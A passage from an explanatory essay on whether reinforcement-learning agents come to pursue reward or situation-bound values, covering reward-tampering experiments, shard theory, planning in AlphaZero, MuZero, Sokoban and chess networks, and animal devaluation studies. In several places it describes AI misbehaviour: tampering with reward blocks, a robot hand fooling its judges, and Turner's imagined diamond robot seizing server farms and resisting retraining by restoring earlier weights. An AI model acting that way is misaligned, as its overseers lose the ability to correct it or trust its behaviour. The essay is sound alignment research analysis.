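About 6 per cent of episodes count as tampering even when the agent gains nothing by it (last row). The decoupled agent could have moved the blocks as easily as the others, but its updates didn't strengthen that behaviour. This supports Turner's advice to look at what each update reinforces.

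It is harder to say whether the ordinary REALab agent wanted reward. It chose reward over apples, but only in one kind of situation, which it had trained in. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. A useful test would be to store the reward in a different pair of blocks after training, with further learning turned off. The agent can read the stored number, so if it wanted a high number, it might look for the new pair. If it had only learned to carry certain blocks to a certain place, it would keep doing that.

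### A button that stops learning

Tampering can also ruin an agent without bringing it much reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three "needs", for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and each step's extra reward is the amount by which the drive falls. This reward's total over a run is the starting drive minus the final drive, so it can never exceed 0.75. The agent earns a separate reward for its actual task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

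Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. Training succeeded in 2 of 80 runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer's agents collected only about 0.7 in discounted reward, although an agent could collect at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and then going through the door to finish the task. An agent that wanted reward would have done that, so the failures don't show that the agents had become addicted to the reset.

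The agents' choices were close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the button less often than random choice would. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar collapse with different reward functions, from 20 successful runs out of 20 to 4. Those agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for random choice. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each press, all 20 runs in the setting he tested succeeded again. The button had kept the agents from learning the task, perhaps because relieving a need earns almost no reward when the needs are already near zero.

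### Does learning the task first protect an agent?

Turner's robot leaves the button alone because it already cares about rubbish. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) came close to testing this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, though their agents learn values instead of adjusting a policy directly. In one gridworld, diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks lose 1. A switch makes rocks earn 10, although the designers still want diamonds. The agents first trained without the switch and learned to favour diamonds. When the switch became available, the ordinary learner still began to exploit it.

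The researchers then gave agents a way to check each surprising experience before learning from it. The agent makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without. It scores the behaviour of both copies by its current estimates of reward, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. In the diamond world, a copy that had learned to go for rocks scored badly, so the agent discarded the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with this check did about as well as agents trained on the reward the designers intended.

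So learning the task first didn't protect the ordinary agents. They also needed to predict how an experience would change them and judge that change by their existing values, and in this case the researchers had to build that ability in. If a more capable agent developed it through training, as Turner's story requires, the agent would be less likely to become a reward optimizer. But the same check would lead it to discard some of its developers' corrections, because a copy trained on a penalty for something the agent valued would also score badly by the agent's current estimates.

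## Could its values stay tied to situations?

Turner's rubbish robot leaves the reward button alone because it already cares about rubbish. Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 as an attempt to explain how such caring forms. They developed it mainly to explain people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced it as a perspective that stresses the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

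### How a shard forms

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Singling out those thoughts is called credit assignment. After many such rewards, the person has a "friendship shard", a learned influence that certain situations activate and that pushes the person towards spending time with friends. In an artificial agent, the policy-gradient update performs the credit assignment.

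A shard can start as little more than a reflex, but it can develop to use the agent's predictions. It can then favour a plan that the agent has never tried because the plan should lead to a certain outcome, which a lookup table with one response for each listed situation can't do. A shard also differs from a utility function because it isn't always active. Turner's example is someone who wants pretzels when there is a bag of them nearby and otherwise doesn't.

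Several shards can influence one decision. In a simple version of the theory, shard i has an activation aᵢ(o), between 0 and 1, that depends on what the agent observes, o. It also gives each action x a score fᵢ(o, x), its "bid". The probability of an action is then proportional to

exp(a₁(o)f₁(o, x) + a₂(o)f₂(o, x) + …)

Suppose the litter robot has a rubbish shard that scores fetching a can at 2 and a charging shard that scores driving to the charger at 3. All other scores are 0. The battery is half full, so the charging shard's activation is 0.3. The rubbish shard's activation is 1 when the can is in view and 0.2 when a box hides it, even though the robot remembers exactly where the can is.

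| Can | Total for fetching | Total for charging | Chance of fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view | 2.0 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Behind the box | 0.4 | 0.9 | 38% |

If the box isn't in the way, fetching the can has the same result in both cases. A robot that ranked outcomes on one scale would have no reason to choose differently.

### The diamond robot

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) follows one imaginary robot from its first reward to superintelligence. The aim is an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, a goal Turner chose because a diamond is much easier to specify than human values. The attempt doesn't count as a failure even if the AI kills everyone. Turner admits he made up many of the details.

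The robot starts with a network that has learned to predict a large body of data and to imitate people in simulation, so it already has a concept of a diamond. The designers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. At first, it learns something like "if a diamond is in view, move towards it". It also picks up accidental habits, such as turning round near walls.

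The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes, and each ends with the robot next to a diamond. Because diamonds appear in every task and mazes in only some, Turner expects the diamond shard to grow the most. The shard also stops depending on the robot seeing a diamond. If the robot predicts that there is one at the end of a maze, the shard makes it more likely to choose moves that lead there.

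Eventually the robot can draft a plan, predict the results and revise it, and the diamond shard favours revisions that lead to more diamonds. The shard could therefore favour taking over server farms, although nobody rewarded the robot for that. The designers also reward the robot for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds over two for certain. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training pushes the robot towards maximizing the expected number of diamonds, at least in similar situations.

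By then it also has a shard for gaining power, which helped in many of the tasks, and weaker shards for reward and human approval. Once the robot understands its own training, it can predict that some updates would weaken its diamond shard and so lead to fewer diamonds. It tries to avoid those updates, or restores an earlier copy of its weights.

Turner's story differs from a single-goal account because the robot has several values, and the situation affects which of them guides it. Its resistance to retraining is less distinctive, since an agent with one goal would also protect that goal from retraining. But an agent that wanted only reward would welcome an update that increased its reward, whereas Turner's robot would resist an update that would lead to fewer diamonds.

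### Does the intended shard win?

Wentworth objected that the designers will make mistakes when giving rewards. If they sometimes mistake cut glass for diamond, a shard for "things that look like diamonds to the designers" gets every reward that a diamond shard gets, plus the mistaken ones, so training should strengthen it more. This is specification gaming, and Wentworth thought nothing in the story ruled it out.

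Pope replied that the robot would have to work out how the designers assign rewards, which is very hard for a learning system. People don't discover their own reward circuitry just by experiencing rewards, and even neuroscientists don't usually make activating it their main goal. Wentworth answered that the robot only needs to learn a simple pattern in the mistakes. He cited a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the human judges.

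Much depends on how a small advantage grows. Suppose the robot earns 1,000 rewards, 20 of them mistakenly for glass. If a shard's strength is proportional to the rewards it can account for, the glass-tolerant shard ends up only slightly stronger than the other, at 1,000 to 980. If each mistaken reward doubles its relative strength, it becomes about a million times stronger. Wentworth originally expected exponential growth, though he later said his objection didn't depend on it, since long training on varied data might have the same effect. Turner expected growth closer to proportional. Pope expected many overlapping shards to survive, which would leave the robot preferring polished stones to rough ones.

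Soares's *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) raises a similar worry, that the robot will care about glittering things, or want to be near diamonds instead of wanting more of them to exist. Turner asked why it wouldn't care about these things as well as diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this a primary way the story could fail, but he thought fairly simple changes to training might fix it.

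Turner's story also depends on early values shaping what the robot learns later. One commenter doubted that this would happen in very large networks, where each update changes the weights less. Training might strengthen every useful influence at once instead of building on whichever came first. The commenter granted that larger networks usually get more data, which could restore the effect. Turner replied, as he had about reward optimizers, that what an RL agent learns depends on how it explores, and a robot that already heads for diamonds will mostly have experiences that involve them.

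Wentworth's objection is stronger against agents trained from scratch. Turner answered it by saying that the robot has a concept of diamonds before the first reward, but no concept of how the designers label things. An agent trained from scratch starts with neither concept, and if glass and diamond always earn the same reward, it may never learn to tell them apart.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope is optimistic partly because he expects AI minds to resemble human ones, since most of their training data will come from people. He also argues that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating a strawberry, so a process that gave an AI a single goal like that would have to work very differently from human learning. The argument from training data doesn't apply to agents trained from scratch, but the argument from child-rearing might,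 if those agents learn enough like children.

### Would the shards merge?

Turner's story ends with something close to a coherent goal-maximizer. A nearby diamond activates the robot's shard for looking at diamonds, and the robot goes to look at it, missing a brief chance to acquire 100 distant diamonds. Acquiring those first and looking at the nearby one afterwards would have been better for both shards. Every shard is therefore better served if the robot rewrites itself to stop making such mistakes. Turner calls this a "values handshake", and it leaves the robot with one stable utility function that is active in every situation.

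Turner therefore accepts part of the consistency claim. He expects consistency to come late, after the agent has learned to understand and change itself, and he expects the final utility function to have several parts. He thinks it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that cares only about diamonds.

Soares complains that Turner's account of reflection amounts to saying that the agent will become able to tell it has shards. The complaint is fair, because what the agent ends up caring about depends on how its shards bargain. Turner's best guess is that each shard's share is roughly proportional to its strength, above some cutoff. He suspects that his own urge to avoid spiders would hardly count. He also thinks having many shards is good, because it raises the chance that at least some of them favour what people want. But Wentworth had already pointed out, in reply to Pope, that a group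 of closely correlated shards could control the agent's behaviour if it held enough of the total weight.

*Value systematization* (2023), by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, describes another way for values to become coherent, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians do this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then lie whenever it seems useful. Ngo worries that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power over the world. In shard terms, a coalition forms and leaves some shards with almost no influence, so he doubts that shards are a good reason to think AI risk is very unlikely.

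Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which he calls conservatism. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, but training also changes them gradually. One commenter asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would ever rewrite itself to care about W, when it could use W as a shortcut in its calculations and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that separate values often conflict or give no clear answer, and that a capable mind will tend to fix parts of its thinking that don't make sense. But another commenter noted that an agent could fix a conflict by adding an exception, such as "honesty comes first, except in emergencies". Chess experts often improve this way, by learning finer rules with more exceptions. So the need to settle conflicts doesn't by itself show that an agent's values will become simpler.

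Ngo accepts that the idea is speculative, and he suspects that AIs may systematize their values less than people do. Brains are smaller than artificial networks could be and learn from less data, so they have more need to simplify. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that values resources in general might come to value only money if it is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. An agent trained entirely in one simulator could end up with similarly narrow values.

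Ngo points out that an agent may not systematize its values until a new situation prompts it to. It could then behave well throughout safety testing without hiding anything, and change only after its developers had deployed it.

### Could an experiment refute it?

The formula for combining bids can describe any policy. If an agent has a single shard that is always active, and the shard's score for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that action, the formula reproduces the policy exactly. Saying that an agent is made of shards therefore rules out no policy until someone specifies what activates each shard and what it favours. Shah made a similar objection to utility functions.

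Proponents of the theory also describe shards in different ways. *Shard Theory*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, allows that shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. But when Wentworth asked whether intelligent shards might each be able to veto the agent's plans, Turner said he didn't expect that. Shards that can negotiate could strike the bargain at the end of Turner's story themselves, but if shards are simpler, the agent as a whole would have to notice the conflict and resolve it.

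Turner accepts that his picture may be wrong and says researchers should settle the matter by looking inside trained networks. He thinks the early training of a future, scaled-up system will probably resemble the later training of its smaller predecessors, so work on present models could be informative. A good test would use an agent's reward history to predict which cues activate which shards, then change the cues while keeping the outcomes fixed. If the agent's choices followed the outcomes regardless of the cues, that would count against the theory. Turner and others later took a similar approach to studying a maze-solving network.

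A result in favour of the theory would apply only to the agent at the stage of training when it was tested. Turner and Ngo both describe how a mixture of values could later become more coherent.

### Partly coherent agents

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that "goal-directed" covers many kinds of behaviour. Companies might want agents that pursue a task sensibly, and training might favour them, but such agents could still fall well short of maximizing a utility function. She also pointed out that nobody knows how strongly training and competition push agents towards coherence, or how much coherence it takes to cause a disaster. A weak push might not lead to a disaster in the time that matters.

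In his 2023 work on scheming, Carlsmith distinguished "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean agent stores its goal separately from the general machinery that pursues it. In a messy agent, goals and skills are mixed together in a set of drives and heuristics, which may still steer the agent reliably towards certain outcomes. The difference affects how easily training could give a capable agent a new goal. A small change might be enough to redirect all of a clean agent's skills, whereas training might have to rework many separate parts of a messy one.

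Turner's robot is messy in this sense for most of the story, and it takes over the world before its shards merge. It can do this because the diamond shard is active in most situations and can use all the robot's planning ability. A shard can also be dangerous without always being in control. Turner notes that the diamond shard might govern the robot during training and the power shard might become stronger after the robot is deployed. In his story, the robot's weak drive for human approval is active mainly around people, so it would do little to restrain the robot if it worked alone in a data centre.

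## Does planning make the agent a maximizer?

Turner limited his argument about reward to model-free methods, which adjust the policy directly. Model-based methods also predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan. Silver and Sutton want their agents to work this way. A planner compares possible futures and picks the one it rates highest. This sounds a lot like maximizing, so Turner's argument might fail for the agents that people hope to build.

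### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero extends AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and a value. The value estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

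AlphaZero searches before it moves, running 800 simulations for every move during training. Each simulation follows a line of imagined moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network estimates that position's value, and the program averages the estimate into the value of each move along the line.

The program prefers to explore moves that have looked good so far, or that the network proposed and the search has neglected. In the version that its successor MuZero uses, the score of a move a is roughly

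Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the move's average value so far, rescaled from 0 to 1. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves. Suppose a chess player has only two legal moves, and the search has run 100 simulations.

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
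| Quiet move | 0.9 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Sacrifice | 0.1 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The next simulation explores the sacrifice, even though the network gave it a low prior probability. If its estimated value stays high, most of the later simulations will explore it too. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the search explored most often.

After each training game, the program adjusts the network to reduce

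(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

where z is the actual result and π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a. (A further term keeps the weights small.) The squared term pulls the value towards the result. The sum pulls the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, so the next search starts with better proposals.

### Where reward enters

The reward in these games is the result, z. It trains the value estimates, and the search also uses it when a simulation reaches the end of a game, because AlphaZero is given the rules and can score a finished game exactly. But a game of Go can last about 200 moves, so in the opening almost none of the 800 simulations get that far, and the search compares mostly learned estimates.

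*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which plans without being given the rules. MuZero learns to turn its observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also predicts a value and the probabilities of actions. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. Even when a simulation runs past the end of a game, MuZero keeps using its predicted value. So when MuZero chooses a move, it maximizes predicted reward rather than actual reward.

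Suppose that after training, someone turns off further learning and reverses the rules of chess, so that the player who gets checkmated wins. AlphaZero, if given the new rules, will find the new kind of win when one is a few moves away, but earlier in the game its value estimates will still steer it towards the old kind. MuZero will play to win by the old rules throughout.

AIXI, the theoretical agent that Turner accepts as a true reward maximizer, has no such gap. It considers every program q that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and follows the policy π with the highest total

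Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

Here ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. R(q, π) is the future reward the policy would collect if the program correctly described the world. AIXI has no learned values that could make it favour anything other than reward. It is also impossible to compute, and Turner thinks even computable approximations would be a bad use of computing power.

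### Does the search optimize reward?

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued with Turner in online comments about systems like AlphaZero. Gwern accused Turner of treating planning as an annoying exception, and argued that people plan and any superintelligence would too.

Gwern regards AlphaZero's network as a cache, a store of answers that the search would otherwise have to work out. Given enough time, the search would follow every line to the end of the game and use the true result instead of the network's estimate, so the network's errors would no longer matter. Gwern also points to how programs with this kind of search play Go. When they are ahead, they give up territory to make the win safer, and when they are behind, they take big risks, which fits a reward that counted only winning and not the margin.

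Turner replied that his conclusion covers AlphaZero, even though his essay analysed only model-free methods. He agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on reward. But AlphaZero mostly searches over estimates it learned from past rewards, so he thinks the whole system could be pursuing something that used to accompany reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He adds that AlphaZero still played extremely well without its search.

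Gwern's example is good evidence against a drive for territory or captured pieces, since a deep enough search will find the positions where capturing a piece loses the game. But it can't show whether the agent pursues reward or winning, because in Go they are the same event. Testing that would require a setting where reward and the intended goal differ, as reward and apples did in REALab, a simulated world where agents could move the blocks that stored their reward. MuZero might do badly there by Turner's standards. It learns to predict whatever reward value it receives, so once it had tried moving the blocks, it would predict a high reward for doing so and plan to move them again.

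It is also hard to tell how much of the optimization comes from the search. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and it kept getting stronger with searches of up to 10 seconds. In Atari video games, it played well with a single simulation, which means following the network's first choice, and the benefit of more simulations levelled off at around 100. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, so much of AlphaZero's strength must have come from its network.

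Search also helps train the network. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning, a model-free method, and the agent learned more slowly and ended up much weaker. Gwern could cite this to show that the network's skill came from search. Turner could accept that and still deny that the finished system pursues reward, because a network's history doesn't determine what it would do if reward no longer matched winning.

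### A learning algorithm inside a network

Gwern's other objection is that model-free training can itself produce a planner, so the argument fails even if it is restricted to model-free methods. One of his examples comes from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. An agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only one usually gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull left. If the designers stop training it and then swap the levers' rewards, it will go on pulling left forever.

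Suppose the designers use the same training method on a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, and let it see its past rewards. During training, they swap which lever pays many times, and the network learns an algorithm for finding out which one does. After training, it switches to the right after a few failures on the left, even though its weights no longer change.

The best time to switch depends on how often swaps happen. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, the bad one does so 10 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a swap has just happened. A failure is nine times as likely after a swap as before one. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99, rise to about 0.8 to 1 after two failures and pass 7 to 1 after three, so the agent should switch after the third. A network trained for long enough would come close to this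 rule without anyone programming it in.

The update rule still works as Turner described, but the network takes reward as an input and acts on it. It is therefore a counterexample to any claim that model-free training can't produce an agent whose behaviour tracks reward. This doesn't show that the network wants reward in general. Gwern himself says a single line of code that switches levers after enough failures could replace it. A planner and that line of code would behave the same way with two levers, and might differ only when the agent met something new, such as a third lever or a way to fake the payout.

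### Looking for plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free recurrent agent that did very well at Sokoban. Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that it solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving. This suggests planning, though a large set of heuristics might also benefit from extra time.

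Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network activity of an agent of this type. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes trained only on the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

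While the agent was thinking, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the agent dropped a short route that was blocked and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with patterns from random probes.

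| Layer of the network | Agent's route | With random patterns | Box's route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step, so they steered the agent throughout the level rather than only giving it a plan at the start. Even so, the agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. During training, it began to benefit from extra thinking time as these internal routes became readable. It also formed sensible plans in kinds of levels it hadn't met in training, including levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared or disappeared.

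This is strong evidence that reward alone can produce planning. Bush and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban almost requires planning, and a network whose grid of memory cells matches the board is well suited to it.

### Chess networks that look ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program trained like AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off its tree search and studied the network alone, which still reaches a rating over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, with 92 per cent accuracy.

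They also replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the later move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important other square gave an average reduction of only 0.55. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5 when they set to zero just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares.

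*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position either, since they deliberately chose puzzles where heuristics would struggle. The network also learned by copying a tree search's choices, so it is weaker evidence than Sokoban that planning arises by itself.

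Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the network acts on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tracks the network's preferred move after each layer. It reports 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer found the right move but the final output was a different one. By similar criteria, the network solved 23,601. Nearly half of the failures were puzzles that end in checkmate. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, and in 97 per cent of them the network's value estimate favoured the right move.

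The later layers seemed to bias the network toward safe, quiet moves and away from sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity against this bias, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed. A habit that works well in most games had overridden a correct calculation. This fits Carlsmith's description of a messy agent, in which skills and drives are mixed together. But a full tree search would usually have found the right move, so an agent with explicit planning can correct some of its network's habits.

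### Must a general agent have a model of the world?

The Sokoban and chess results are about particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. The agent takes a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another, and its policy chooses actions to achieve it. The number of steps in a goal is its depth, n. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

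It also assumes a simple world. The number of states is finite, the agent sees the whole state, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. If an action leads to some result with probability P, then anyone who can query the policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the litter robot grips a wet can successfully 80 per cent of the time, and δ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of depth 51, the error in estimating that probability is at most 8 percentage points. At depth 501, it is less than 3. Even if the robot achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error at depth 501 would be at most 8 points.

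The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, the robot might have to signal either that at most k of its next 50 grips will succeed or that more than k will, and then make the attempts. A competent robot will switch signals when k is around 40, which shows that its grip works about 80 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

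Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that an agent doesn't need a world model if its goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action. They also stress that their main result shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

The theorem supports the view that an agent which succeeds at long, varied tasks must know a lot about how its world works, but it doesn't support the consistency claim. The agent is given its goal from outside, and the theorem covers it only if it will pursue one goal as competently as another. Such an agent would collect litter or scatter it, depending on which it was told to do. This is closer to Christiano's system, which can answer questions about how to maximize X or Y without wanting either, than to an agent with a lasting goal of its own.

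### What planning adds

Planning makes an agent more consistent over the steps its search covers. The litter robot with contradictory values went to the leaves because it undervalued standing next to the can. Looking one step further ahead would have corrected that value without the robot having to visit the can. Training the network on the search result, as AlphaZero does, would then pass the correction on to the network.

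Planning also lets an agent change how it pursues a goal when something gets in the way, as the Sokoban agent did when walls appeared. But the values a planner uses to compare futures come from training, and so far they have mostly covered one task at a time. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, so we can't test whether it would pursue the same goal in both.

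Silver and Sutton propose agents that would each plan across many tasks for years. If such an agent had one value function for all of its tasks, planning would push its behaviour towards whatever had a high value under that function, and it would look much more like a coherent goal-maximizer. If its values instead changed with the situation, it would plan well but for different goals at different times.

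Even a single value function would be only an estimate, and a planner that searches for the highest estimate tends to choose options whose value is overestimated. AlphaZero reduces this problem by averaging over many positions, so that errors partly cancel. Averaging helps less if the errors are all in the same direction, as they might be in kinds of situations the agent has never experienced. The agent could then pursue something its designers never rewarded, and planning would make the agent better at getting it.

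## What do animals and humans show?

Rats and people also learn from reward, and both sides of the dispute cite them as evidence. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed a test of whether a trained animal acts to get an outcome or just repeats what has worked before.

### Spoiling the food

In a procedure called outcome devaluation, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it with something that makes it sick after eating them. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn from the test itself. If the rat now presses less, it must have learned that pressing produces pellets and be taking their new value into account, and psychologists call its pressing goal-directed.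 If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit, which the surroundings trigger regardless of the food's value.

After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). The conditions of training also matter. According to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when the lever always works. When rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. In a later experiment, pressing became a habit if every tone brought at least one pellet, but not if only half of the tones did.

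Bouton suggests that rats pay less attention to their actions once the reward becomes predictable. Standard RL algorithms have no such mechanism, so an artificial agent may not show the same pattern. Bouton also reports that habits depend more on surroundings than goal-directed actions do, and that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again. A rat's habit is therefore much like a contextual heuristic, but it can suppress a goal that the rat still has.

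Researchers have found it much harder to create habits in people. In a study by Tricomi and colleagues, people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had trained for one day cut back. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, two of them close copies of that study, and found no effect of extra training in any of the five. In one of the copies, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group averaged 1,897, yet both groups cut back on the snack they were full of.

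Two other teams have since failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Those teams found that most people in both groups hadn't adjusted their pressing, and suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, so they used money instead of snacks and devalued one outcome by making it a financial loss. Most of their 107 participants behaved in a goal-directed way, however long they had trained, and habit-like pressing was more likely among those who had misunderstood the instructions.

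People show their habits more clearly when they must respond very quickly. Given more time, the same people act on their goals. This is some reason to expect that an agent with enough time to plan would also override its learned reactions.

But passing the test doesn't show that someone is a coherent goal-maximizer. If someone stops working for popcorn when they are full, the value of popcorn affects that action, but their choices overall may not serve a single ranking of outcomes. A shard that uses predictions could also pass the test.

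### Two steps to a reward

A second test distinguishes the model-free and model-based learning that the previous section described. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people make 201 two-stage choices. They first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent. On whichever screen appeared, they made a second choice, which might win them money. The chances of winning changed slowly throughout the experiment.

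Suppose the left symbol leads to pink 70 per cent of the time and to blue otherwise, while the right symbol does the reverse. Someone picks right, lands on pink by chance and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick right again, because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner raises its estimate of pink's value and favours left, which is more likely to lead there. If its estimate of winning on pink rises from 50 to 60 per cent and blue stays at 50, left is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 and right is worth 0.53.

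| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switches | Repeats |

People used both strategies. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that planning brought little extra reward in the original version of the task, so these proportions probably depend on the task. Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains and found that the signal in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value. People are therefore only partly the kind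 of learner that Turner's argument about reward covers.

The test is weaker evidence of how an agent works inside. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on a version of the task, and its choices had the model-based pattern. The paper cautions that this pattern has other possible explanations. For example, the network might have learned the last column of the table as a rule, without predicting which screen would follow.

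### Devaluation for an artificial agent

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents, though they don't report running it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, set the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, and then test both copies without feedback.

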